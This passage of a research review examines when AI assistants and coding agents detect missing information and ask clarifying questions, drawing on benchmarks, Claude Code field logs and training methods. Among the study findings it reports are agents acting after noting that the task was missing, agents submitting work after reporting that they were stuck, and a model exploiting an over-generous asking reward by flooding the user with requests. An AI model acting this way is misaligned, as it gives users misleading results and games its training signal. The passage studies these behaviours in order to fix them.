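### Noticing during the task

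The Judge version has an inherent weakness because its question suggests the answer. Su and Cardie list four signs of ambiguity in their judging prompt and ask the model for the possible interpretations. A model that finds some can recognise a gap when told to look for one, but it may not have looked for one while answering.

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives the tester more direct evidence. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to label each sentence of the reasoning by whether it states that information is missing. "The user hasn't said how many minutes they use" would count, but "Let's assume 300 minutes" would not unless the sentence also said that the figure was missing. The labels had a balanced accuracy of 87% on a test set. A sentence stating that information is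 missing is good evidence that the model noticed the gap, but the lack of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the model missed it, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", a gap that should be impossible to miss. The tasks took place in three text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The agents could still see what they had done so far and what they could do next, and their instructions told them to write an analysis and then either act or ask a question.

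All five models acted in some of these situations. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of them, acted in 81% of its responses on household chores, 37% on science experiments and 95% on shopping, and asked questions about the task in the rest. In the household simulation, it acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious, such as opening a cabinet after carrying something to it, but 29% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

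Assistants sometimes wrote in their analysis that the task was missing and then acted anyway, and sometimes didn't mention it, so two of the four causes appeared in the same test. HiL-Bench found something similar at the end of a task, where an agent may report that it is stuck and then submit its work anyway. Opening a cabinet by mistake does little harm, so some of the household actions could be reasonable exploration. Exploration is a less plausible explanation for the shopping actions, because the obvious next step there is often to buy the product.

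Wen and colleagues found that in three of four conditions, when agents noticed a gap and stated an assumption, their research reports lost more quality than when they showed no sign of noticing. They suggest this is because agents notice serious gaps and miss mild ones, which are easier to guess correctly. If so, the greater loss came from the gaps themselves, and stating an assumption didn't make up for the missing information.

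### Coding agents that have someone to ask

The effect of letting an agent ask is easier to see in coding, because automated tests show whether its solution works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports of software problems, all of which human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each. Six models then worked in three settings: with the full report, with the summary and no one to ask, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report.

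In the third setting, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back details and that it had to ask about them. The agent didn't have to notice that details were missing, so this setting tests only whether it can ask useful questions and use the replies. Every model solved significantly more problems than with the summary alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

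A second experiment tested whether agents noticed missing information. Each agent received either the full report or the summary, with one of three invitations to ask questions. In the neutral version, the agent was told to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate version, it was told to check carefully for missing details first. In the strong version, it was told that its success depended on having every relevant detail. Each cell shows the share of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, followed by the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

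| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask, Sonnet 4 and Llama both asked about far more of the summaries. Llama's judgment didn't improve, because it also asked about nearly all the full reports. Sonnet 4 asked about fewer of the full reports, so it could apparently tell the two kinds of report apart all along, but the neutral invitation wasn't enough to make it act on the difference.

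Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, no matter how it was invited to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to a fixed routine for this kind of problem. For the compulsory setting, they had to add a separate phase in which it could only write questions. It then asked six per problem on average and extracted more information than any other model. Some of its guesses were also good. For example, on a problem about two-digit years, it used what it remembered of technical standards to guess correctly what the user wanted.

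These error rates have two weaknesses. The team counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, but it also reports that the Claude Sonnet models tend to explore the code before asking, so they may have asked about some of the "missed" gaps later. The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete reports from real users, which usually include code or error messages, so gaps in real reports are probably harder to spot.

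If an agent overlooks gaps because it is also doing the task, having a second agent look for them may help. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on vague versions of the same 500 problems. One agent wrote the code while another watched its progress for signs that information was missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

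*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised version of the paper, reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of tasks with no one to ask and 70.4% with complete instructions. The pair therefore recovered almost all of that 15.6-point difference, and the single agent about two fifths. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages.

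Both arrangements used the same model, so the single agent's lower score doesn't reflect a basic inability to recognise gaps. The second agent's job resembles the Judge version of the phone request, repeated throughout the task. Some of the gain might come from the extra computation. Edwards and Schuster could check this by testing a version where the second agent reviews the code but can't ask anything.

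The pair with Sonnet 4.5 asked no questions on 31% of the problems and solved 77% of those. An agent with no one to ask solved 78% of the same problems, far above its overall rate, so it didn't need help on most of them. A pair using Kimi K2.6, an open model, matched the Sonnet pair's overall solve rate of 69.4% but asked questions on 87% of the problems, with nearly nine questions each time compared with the Sonnet pair's three.

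*CONTRA* (2026), a more recent method, is better at finding the right questions. It generates a wide range of possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it achieved a higher F1 than Edwards and Schuster's method on a different coding test with each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also criticises methods that rely on the model to decide whether to ask, because they often miss necessary questions. So failing to notice missing information is still part of the problem for recent models.

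Sometimes an agent doesn't ask because its instructions let it count a guess as an answer. In HiL-Dynamics, the standard guidance told agents to ask only if they couldn't resolve a gap from the existing code. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Code passed 22% more tasks under a stricter version that didn't let agents count a guess as an answer. Under the standard guidance, the agent had been guessing the answers to questions it should have asked.

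For an agent that recognises a gap but carries on, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a check before every action. The agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. This rating is separate from the agent's confidence in its next action, because an agent can be quite sure how to sign someone up for plan A without knowing whether they want it. But an agent that rates clear requests as incomplete, as most of Su and Cardie's models did, would constantly ask unnecessary questions, so the developer has to set the threshold using control items.

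### Using disagreement between sampled answers

Instead of asking a model whether a request is complete, a developer can have it answer several times and see whether the answers agree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, call their version belief-augmented generation. The model answers a question ten times, with some randomness in each attempt. It then receives the question again along with all ten answers, and uses them to choose what to do:

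- If the answers largely agree, it should answer.
- If they differ because they interpret the question differently, it should ask the user which meaning is right.
- If they contradict each other on the facts, it should abstain, since it probably doesn't know.

If six of ten answers recommend plan A "for a typical 300 minutes" and four recommend plan B "for light callers", the assistant should ask how many minutes the user needs. If the answers instead quote five different prices for plan B, knowing the user's minutes won't help, so the assistant should look up the price or say that it doesn't know.

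Baan and colleagues tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, with another model playing a user who had one particular meaning in mind. By default, the models asked or abstained on only 3% of the questions. The table shows accuracy for two of the models. The middle column is a version of Choose in which the model is told about the three options but doesn't see any sampled answers.

| Model | Default | Told to choose | Told to choose, with ten answers |
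|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 43% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 67% | 70% |

(The last column is for the best of three prompts.)

Accuracy here excludes questions on which the model abstained, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones. Qwen improved mainly in this way. For Gemini, the stronger model, most of the gain came from offering the three options alone. Its requests for clarification were also better targeted with only the options: 77% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous, compared with 64% when it also had the ten answers.

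One reason is that models sometimes treat their own mistakes as evidence of an ambiguity that doesn't exist. If the ten answers name different actors for one role, the model may baffle the user by asking which film they mean, as though there were several.

The opposite error is more worrying in the phone plan example. If the model assumes 300 minutes every time, all ten answers will recommend plan A, and the tester won't see the gap. Baan and colleagues saw signs of this in some models, which seemed to stick to one familiar reading even when the question specified another. Sampling can reveal a gap that the model fills in different ways, but the tester still needs the Judge version to find one that the model always fills the same way.

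### From the pattern of results to a remedy

A model may show different patterns on different requests, so the tester should look for the most common one over many requests.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the incomplete request and its control alike, and when invited asks about both or neither | It can't recognise the gap | Have a separate agent or program look for gaps, or train the model on matched pairs of complete and incomplete requests |
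| Names the minutes when judging and chooses to ask, but answers silently by default | It overlooks the gap while answering, or notices it and carries on | Make it rate the request before it answers, and require a question above a threshold |
| Ignores every invitation, but asks good questions when it has to | It follows a fixed routine | Add a separate step for questions before the work starts |
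| Names the minutes but chooses to answer, then asks when the wrong plan would cost $192 | It judged a guess good enough | Have it state the assumption or give the 120-minute condition |
| Asks as soon as it learns that a user is available, without any hint about what is missing | It had no one to ask | Give it a way to ask, or have it list its assumptions when it works unattended |
| Gives sampled answers that contradict each other on facts such as plan B's price | It doesn't know the facts | Let it look them up, or have it say that it doesn't know |

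## Measuring questions in real use

The tests described so far use requests that somebody deliberately made incomplete. Logs of real use can show how often an assistant asks questions across the ordinary mix of requests, how people respond, and how the product built around the model affects both. But nobody has marked which of those requests had a decisive gap, so researchers can't calculate recall or precision from the logs alone. An assistant may rarely ask because it misses gaps or because its users leave few.

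### What to count

Suppose an assistant asks a user "How many minutes do you call in a month?" and then "Shall I switch you to plan B now?", and the app then shows a box asking for permission to open the carrier's website. That could count as one, two or three questions, because only the first seeks missing information and the box comes from the app rather than the model.

Questions are easiest to count when the assistant has a special tool for asking them, because each use leaves an entry in the log. Counting these entries misses questions the assistant asks in ordinary text. A language model can find those by reading every reply, but it will mislabel some.

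Counting the questions an assistant asks in real use can overstate how often it seeks missing information. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses the logs of one project in which a person and several coding agents worked to speed up low-level code. Claude Code asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current state. Many of those 24 may have been proposals to finish rather than requests for information.

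The difference between models also depends on whether we count sessions with questions or total questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 test sessions on office tasks for each model. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, 2.3 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in 23%. But GPT-5.2 averaged 1.71 questions in the sessions where it asked, while Sonnet asked one each time, so GPT-5.2 asked 3.9 times as many questions in total.

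Neither unit shows the burden on someone who runs several agents at once. If five agents each ask one question an hour, each agent's rate is low, but the person is interrupted five times an hour. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation and separate three burdens: being notified of a question, answering it, and the delay to the task. An agent in their model can also keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. A log of only answered questions would miss the delays and the withdrawn questions, so evaluators should record when each question appeared and what happened to it.

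### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published field study of these questions and covers late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit of measurement is the turn, which lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

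The team compared 500,000 interactive sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often as tasks got harder, but their rate rose more slowly. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's chart, which shows that on the most complex goals Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. Claude's rate of asking on the simplest tasks must therefore have been below 8.2%.

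Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but turns on complex tasks probably last longer and involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random would ask in a larger share of them. Measuring questions per decision or per hour of work would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

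People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean that Claude asked fewer questions, but the two are easy to confuse in a log.

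### Why Claude Code stopped

Anthropic also had Claude read 500,000 completed turns, give a reason for each stop and group similar reasons. These were the most common:

| Reason for stopping | Share | What the user had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A decision |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Information |
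| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Information |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A decision |

So 46% of stops sought information and 46% sought a decision or approval. The remaining 8% had less common reasons.

The boundary between the two halves is blurry. "Do you want the cheapest plan or the one with better coverage?" offers a choice between approaches, but it also asks how much the user values coverage, which is a decisive gap that only they can fill. When an assistant asks for test results, the answer is often something the user didn't know when they wrote the request. Only the 13% clearly matches what most of the tests in earlier sections measure, an omission in the request itself, so an assistant could do very well on those tests and still handle most of its stops badly.

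The reasons people gave for interrupting Claude roughly indicate which questions it failed to ask. In 32% of interruptions, the user stepped in to provide missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users supplied a fact that Claude could have asked for, while others fixed an ordinary mistake. Counting the first group would give only a lower limit on missed questions, because people don't interrupt when they haven't noticed that Claude made an assumption.

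Claude assigned all these labels, and for privacy reasons the team couldn't read the conversations to check them. With samples this large, labelling errors probably matter far more than chance. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes one such error, in which Claude, if required to judge every conversation, makes a judgment even when nothing in the conversation supports it. Asking Claude "What was wrong with this question?" would therefore lead it to report faults in good questions. Researchers can address this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

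### A second dataset with a much lower rate

Outside researchers have since studied the same product and found far fewer questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
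| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Turns in which Claude Code asked | 16.4% on the most complex goals | 3.0% to 3.2% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 7.1% on the most complex goals | 3.5% to 5.2% |

Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it in Anthropic's data, but less often in SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues call the difference in how often Claude asked surprising, and conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance.

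Part of the difference comes from comparing the hardest tasks with all tasks. The way questions were counted probably explains much of the rest. SWE-chat's example of a request for clarification is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool Claude Code uses to show the user a set of options. If the team counted only those calls, a turn that ended with "Which of these would you prefer?" in plain text would not count as a question. The two datasets are closer on interruptions, which leave a clear mark in the log.

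Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If every turn had the same independent chance of containing a question, about half of such sessions would include at least one question at the 16.4% rate, compared with about an eighth at the 3.1% rate. Rerunning both methods on the public SWE-chat logs would show how much of the gap between the two rates comes from plain-text questions.

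Comparisons within SWE-chat are more reliable than its absolute rate because they use the same method throughout. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested, possibly because a wrong guess about what to build wastes more work than a wrong guess about what to explain. The overall rate stayed fairly stable from January to September, even though developers released several new models during those months. Either the newer models weren't asking noticeably more, or a change in users and tasks hid an increase.

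Developers' reports on new models contain little comparable evidence. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a potentially harmful request earlier than previous models did, for instance by asking a question. That result concerns safety and doesn't show how often the model asks ordinary users for missing details.

### How the product changes the rate

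A model can ask questions more or less often without any change to the model. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and its questions also depend on all three.

How often an assistant asks questions depends partly on the product it runs in. In the HiL-Dynamics tests, Codex asked far more often once it had a tool for asking users questions and stricter instructions. A research product that opens every session with a round of questions would have a per-session question rate of 100%, regardless of the model or how complete the request was.

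Planning modes let users supply missing information by responding to a plan instead of answering a question. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent presents a plan before it changes anything. The AI Agent Index's entry on *Claude Code* compares the product in this mode to a simple chatbot, whereas with automatic approval it can take many steps alone. In SWE-chat, the call that ends planning made up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. A user who rejects a plan because it assumes the wrong database has supplied a missing fact, just as if the agent had asked "Which database?", but the log shows an interruption instead of a question.

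Some products may give an agent fewer chances to end its turn with a question. The project in *Ask, Don't Equip*, for example, used a "stop hook", a script that runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work. The hook sent the agent back 59 times.

The user's instructions about supervision can matter even more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. Two companies could report very different question rates for the same model because one has more cautious customers. Comparing models in the field therefore requires the same product, settings and kind of user.

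### Judging whether a question helped

A reply is the easiest sign of usefulness to observe, but it is weak evidence because the user has little choice but to answer when an agent has stopped work. A better sign is that the reply changed the result. Suppose the assistant asks about minutes, the user says 85, and the assistant recommends plan B. If it would have recommended plan B anyway, the question achieved nothing, but the log doesn't show what it would have recommended without asking. Rerunning the request without the question and comparing the recommendations can partly show whether the question made a difference.

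Simply comparing sessions with and without questions is misleading. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on tasks they also failed when given a standard version of the request than on other tasks (31% against 26% for action tasks, and 7.5% against 2.9% for information tasks). Because they asked more on hard tasks, the questions would look harmful even if they made no difference.

Asking a question can also cause a task to fail. In one example, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The agent succeeded on the standard request, where it asked nothing. Simulated users may invent such details more readily than people do, but real users can also give confident answers that are wrong. A measure that treats every answered question as a success would count these four failed runs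 as successes.

The later Anthropic study has a better way to judge outcomes, although Anthropic developed it to study users' expertise. Claude rates whether the person achieved their goal, and a stricter measure also requires hard evidence such as passing tests or a saved change. The team then compares sessions with similar users and the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. Comparing sessions with and without questions in the same way would remove some of the bias, though some tasks would still be harder than others in the same category.

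Signs of annoyance are harder to interpret. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts, by correcting or rejecting the agent's work or reporting a failure in it. The model that labelled these prompts matched human annotators on whether a prompt was pushback in only 79% of a test set. Pushback also includes useful correction as well as irritation, and it is better evidence about the agent's work than about any earlier question.

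Leaving is also ambiguous, since someone who reads "plan B below 120 minutes, otherwise plan A" and closes the window may have exactly what they need. In Anthropic's data, 7% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help to continue alone. The later study uses a narrower definition, counting a session as abandoned only if it ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. By that measure, novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions and everyone else 5% to 7%, so an average over all users could hide the effect of a question that confuses only beginners. SWE-chat is particularly unsuited to measuring abandonment because if a developer gives up and discards the agent's work, the dataset leaves out the session, including any question that drove them away.

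Useless questions are easier to find when they ask for something the user has already said, because a log contains the user's earlier statements but not everything they left out. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% asked about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% about one they had already stated, and 23% about neither. Someone measuring real conversations could look for questions about requirements already stated, then separate requests for confirmation before a risky step from questions whose answer the assistant had overlooked.

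For the rest, a developer could run an experiment. Whenever the assistant is about to ask a low-stakes question, the product would randomly either show the question or have the assistant state an assumption and continue. Comparing corrections, finished tasks and time spent would show whether asking helped, without anyone guessing what the user needed. For the phone plans, half the users would see "How many minutes do you call in a month?" and the other half "Plan B, assuming about 85 minutes". The developer could ask both groups for their actual minutes at the end, to catch wrong assumptions that users didn't notice.

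## Training an assistant to ask the right amount

If an experiment like this shows that an assistant asks too little, its developer can try to train it to ask more. The usual training methods discourage questions, though, and rewarding questions too much can produce an assistant that hardly ever answers.

### Why ordinary training favours direct answers

Developers usually train assistants on human preferences. A rater reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible next replies. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies like those raters pick.

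Suppose a rater compares two replies to the phone-plan request: "Plan B is cheaper" and "How many minutes do you call in a month?" The first looks complete, while the second hasn't helped yet, and the rater never sees the recommendation it would lead to. If plan B has a 60% chance of being right, the first reply gives a correct recommendation 60% of the time, and the second gives none until the user answers. After that answer, the assistant can recommend the right plan to every user who knows their minutes.

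Herlihy, Neville and colleagues point out in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that raters also have to guess what the user wanted. A rater who spends hours on the phone might think "Plan A is cheaper" is obviously right and not notice that any information is missing.

In a test with GPT-4 and simulated users who wanted film recommendations, the team showed how misleading an early judgment can be. Questions scored zero at first because they recommended nothing, but they scored much higher after one more exchange, especially when the original request had left out most of what the user wanted.

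Training on tasks with checkable answers creates a different problem. As Trinh and colleagues note, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked about it. If nobody can reply during training, asking a question wastes a turn.

Adding a simulated user to training may not be enough to teach a model when to ask. In an experiment from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a small model could ask a simulated user questions but was rewarded only for its final answers. After training, it asked for clarification on roughly 9% of ambiguous questions and 4% of clear ones. The model had asked no questions before reinforcement learning, which can only reward behavior that a model tries.

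### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation run on before anyone rates it:

1. A model writes six possible questions and one direct answer to a request.
2. Several users who want different answers reply to each question.
3. The model uses each reply to give a final answer.
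4. Each question or direct answer scores the share of users who got what they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.
5. Training raises the probability of the higher-scoring response in each pair, compared with the lower-scoring one.

A program simulated the users in the experiment, though human raters could do this instead. The requests were real Google searches with answers from human annotators, and each distinct answer represented one user.

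The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The F1 scores here measure how well the model's answers matched the ones users wanted, unlike the F1 for questions in earlier sections.

| Training | Model turns per request | Ambiguous requests | Unambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Always asks, from written examples | 2 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus ratings of the question alone | 2 | 26.7 | 36.2 |
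| The same, plus ratings after the user's reply | 2 | 31.7 | 42.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with ratings after the reply | 1.57 | 25.1 | 35.2 |

The ratings of questions alone came from an existing program trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They barely helped, which suggests that single-reply ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. The program only compared questions with one another, so this isn't quite evidence that raters prefer answers over questions. Zhang and colleagues and Herlihy and colleagues both present that preference as a conjecture.

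Asking also raised the score by nearly 12 points on unambiguous requests, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the correct answer, and although the team discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. A real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give such hints. Hints may also explain some of the gain on ambiguous requests.

The model that could choose whether to ask didn't become much better at recognising ambiguity. In a test with Llama 2, its choices matched human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often. It did somewhat better at answering directly when it already had the right answer (61.9% against 55.4%). The training therefore improved the model's questions more than its judgment of when to ask them.

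### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewards these two skills separately. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same request, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely.

CIGAsk teaches the model when to ask by adding 0.3 to the score if the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 if the model answers an ambiguous request without asking or asks about a clear one. It teaches the model how to ask by rewarding questions according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. For example, "Which period are you asking about?" earns a reward because the reply, "as of December 31, 2019", identifies one figure in a table. "Could you provide more context?" earns little if the user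 just repeats the request.

The table shows what happened on 1,952 questions about financial tables when the team removed one or both rewards.

| Rewards, besides the one for a correct answer | Answer F1 | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Only how to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Only when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

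The full method finds most of the gaps, but its 26% rate of needless asking is high when most requests are clear. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary.

### Rewarding an agent for finding gaps

Trinh and colleagues tried a different reward on the HiL-Bench tasks. An agent earns 0.3 for each question about a planted gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already resolved. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the share of gaps it found, but nothing for completing the task.

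In a task with four gaps, four good questions earn 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, or 0.55 per gap, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a gap. This allows many bad questions, but that may be useful early in training, when the agent rarely asks.

The team trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for coding and databases. In both domains, recall and precision rose, and the agent passed more tasks. Training only on one domain also improved the agent's questions in the other, though less than training in the same domain did.

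Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than habits specific to databases or code, but their results can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation. The model may have learned to ask roughly four specific questions per task. Both domains used the same tool for asking and the same simulated colleague, and every task had three to five gaps. HiL-Bench has no control items, so it would never have penalized this habit.

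### Getting labels from disagreement between models

All these methods depend on people having marked the gaps or supplied the possible answers. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, create their training data without human labels, by checking whether different models give the same answer:

1. Five models answer the request, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing.
2. The program computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. If three recommend plan A and two plan B, it is 0.67.
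3. If the entropy is at least 0.45, the request counts as needing a question. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, so a single dissenting model is enough.
4. Another model judges separately whether the request lacks important information. If it disagrees with the entropy test, a further model decides.
5. For requests that need a question, a model writes three questions and imagines the user's reply to each. The five models then answer again, and the program keeps the question that reduces entropy most.

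The team used about 10,000 of these examples to train Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The trained model works alone, so users don't have to wait for five others. The table shows how often it made the right choice between asking and answering on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Always asking | Llama 3.1 8B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 61% | 82% |
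| CLAMBER | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| IN3 | 88% | 79% | 87% |

The improvement on ClariLM-test is substantial, although its requests are synthetic. The gain on CLAMBER is smaller. The IN3 result is weak evidence of judgment about when to ask, because an assistant that asked every time would do slightly better. Before the GRPO stage, choosing training questions by entropy raised the share of the time the model asked about the right kind of missing information on ClariLM-test from 43% to 55%.

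Entropy was a rough guide to whether a question was needed, and it conflicted with the other model's judgment on 52% of the training examples. One reason may be that models' answers also vary when they lack the facts. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) argues that an assistant should ask when the user's intent is unclear and knowing it would let the assistant answer correctly. Its method therefore simulates several users' replies to a clarifying question and measures how much the users' intentions vary, rather than how much the answers vary. This method performed best in four of the six combinations of model and task tested.

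Comparing different models exposes some assumptions that one model always makes. On IN3, repeatedly sampling a single model flagged 34% of requests, while using several models flagged 73%. But CLAIM's entropy test still misses a gap that all five models fill with the same guess.

### When asking pays too well

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the reward can matter a lot. Its tests give a model an image that doesn't contain enough information, such as one of an object hidden behind blocks. The model then chooses from a list of options, which include naming the object, saying it doesn't know, and asking the user for help, such as moving the blocks.

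The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, on sketches and cropped photographs. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports roughly 27,000 training examples. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, and a valid request for help earned a preset amount, which the team varied. The team also tested the model on other tasks, including ChangeIt, in which it can ask to see earlier or later frames of a video.

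| Reward for asking | Accuracy on ChangeIt | Requests per item |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

A valid request always earns its reward, while an answer earns 1 only if it is right. If the reward for asking is 0.75, the model does best to answer when it is more than 75% sure. If the reward for asking is 1, answering can never earn more than asking, so the model has no reason to answer even when it can see the object clearly.

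The training also scored each reply separately, so the model never learned that the user still has no answer after an eighteenth request for information. In preference training, scoring single replies makes questions look worthless, but here it made them look as good as the answer.

The results for 0.5 and 0.75 are close, so the reward doesn't need to be exact. An equal reward doesn't always cause a collapse. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, trained with a reward of 1 for asking, averaged 40.7% over all seven tasks, up from 4.5%, and made 3.7 requests per item. But a developer has little reason to risk a collapse when a lower reward works.

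Training can also teach a model to ask too few questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a model to identify which item in a shop a customer means. The model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, so a question raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. They ran GRPO five times. In one run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed at least two. GRPO gave each conversation one score, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation got equal credit.

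Their alternative trains only a small component that chooses whether to ask or answer, and leaves the model that writes the questions and answers unchanged. All five runs learned almost the same behaviour, and over 99% of the decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item still fits. A programmer could have written that rule by hand in this test, because the model receives a list of the possible items. For the phone plans, the equivalent rule would be to ask while either plan could still be cheaper.

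### How far prompts go

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can change its instructions. Herlihy and colleagues tested two instructions on GPT-4. Telling the model to consider whether it had enough information barely changed its behaviour. It did better when told to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer. With this second instruction, it asked more when a lot was missing and answered directly when nothing was, although it often asked more than three questions at once for the vaguest requests.

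Weaker models are worse at choosing whether to ask or answer. In the CIGAsk experiments, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B that could do either at each turn asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. On ProactiveBench, average accuracy rose from 17.5% to 25.8% when models received hints about how the user could help, but this was still no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking for help until they reached the limit.

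Stricter instructions also helped Codex far more than Claude Code in the HiL-Dynamics tests described earlier. A prompt can change how often an assistant asks, but a developer has to test whether the assistant now asks about the right things.

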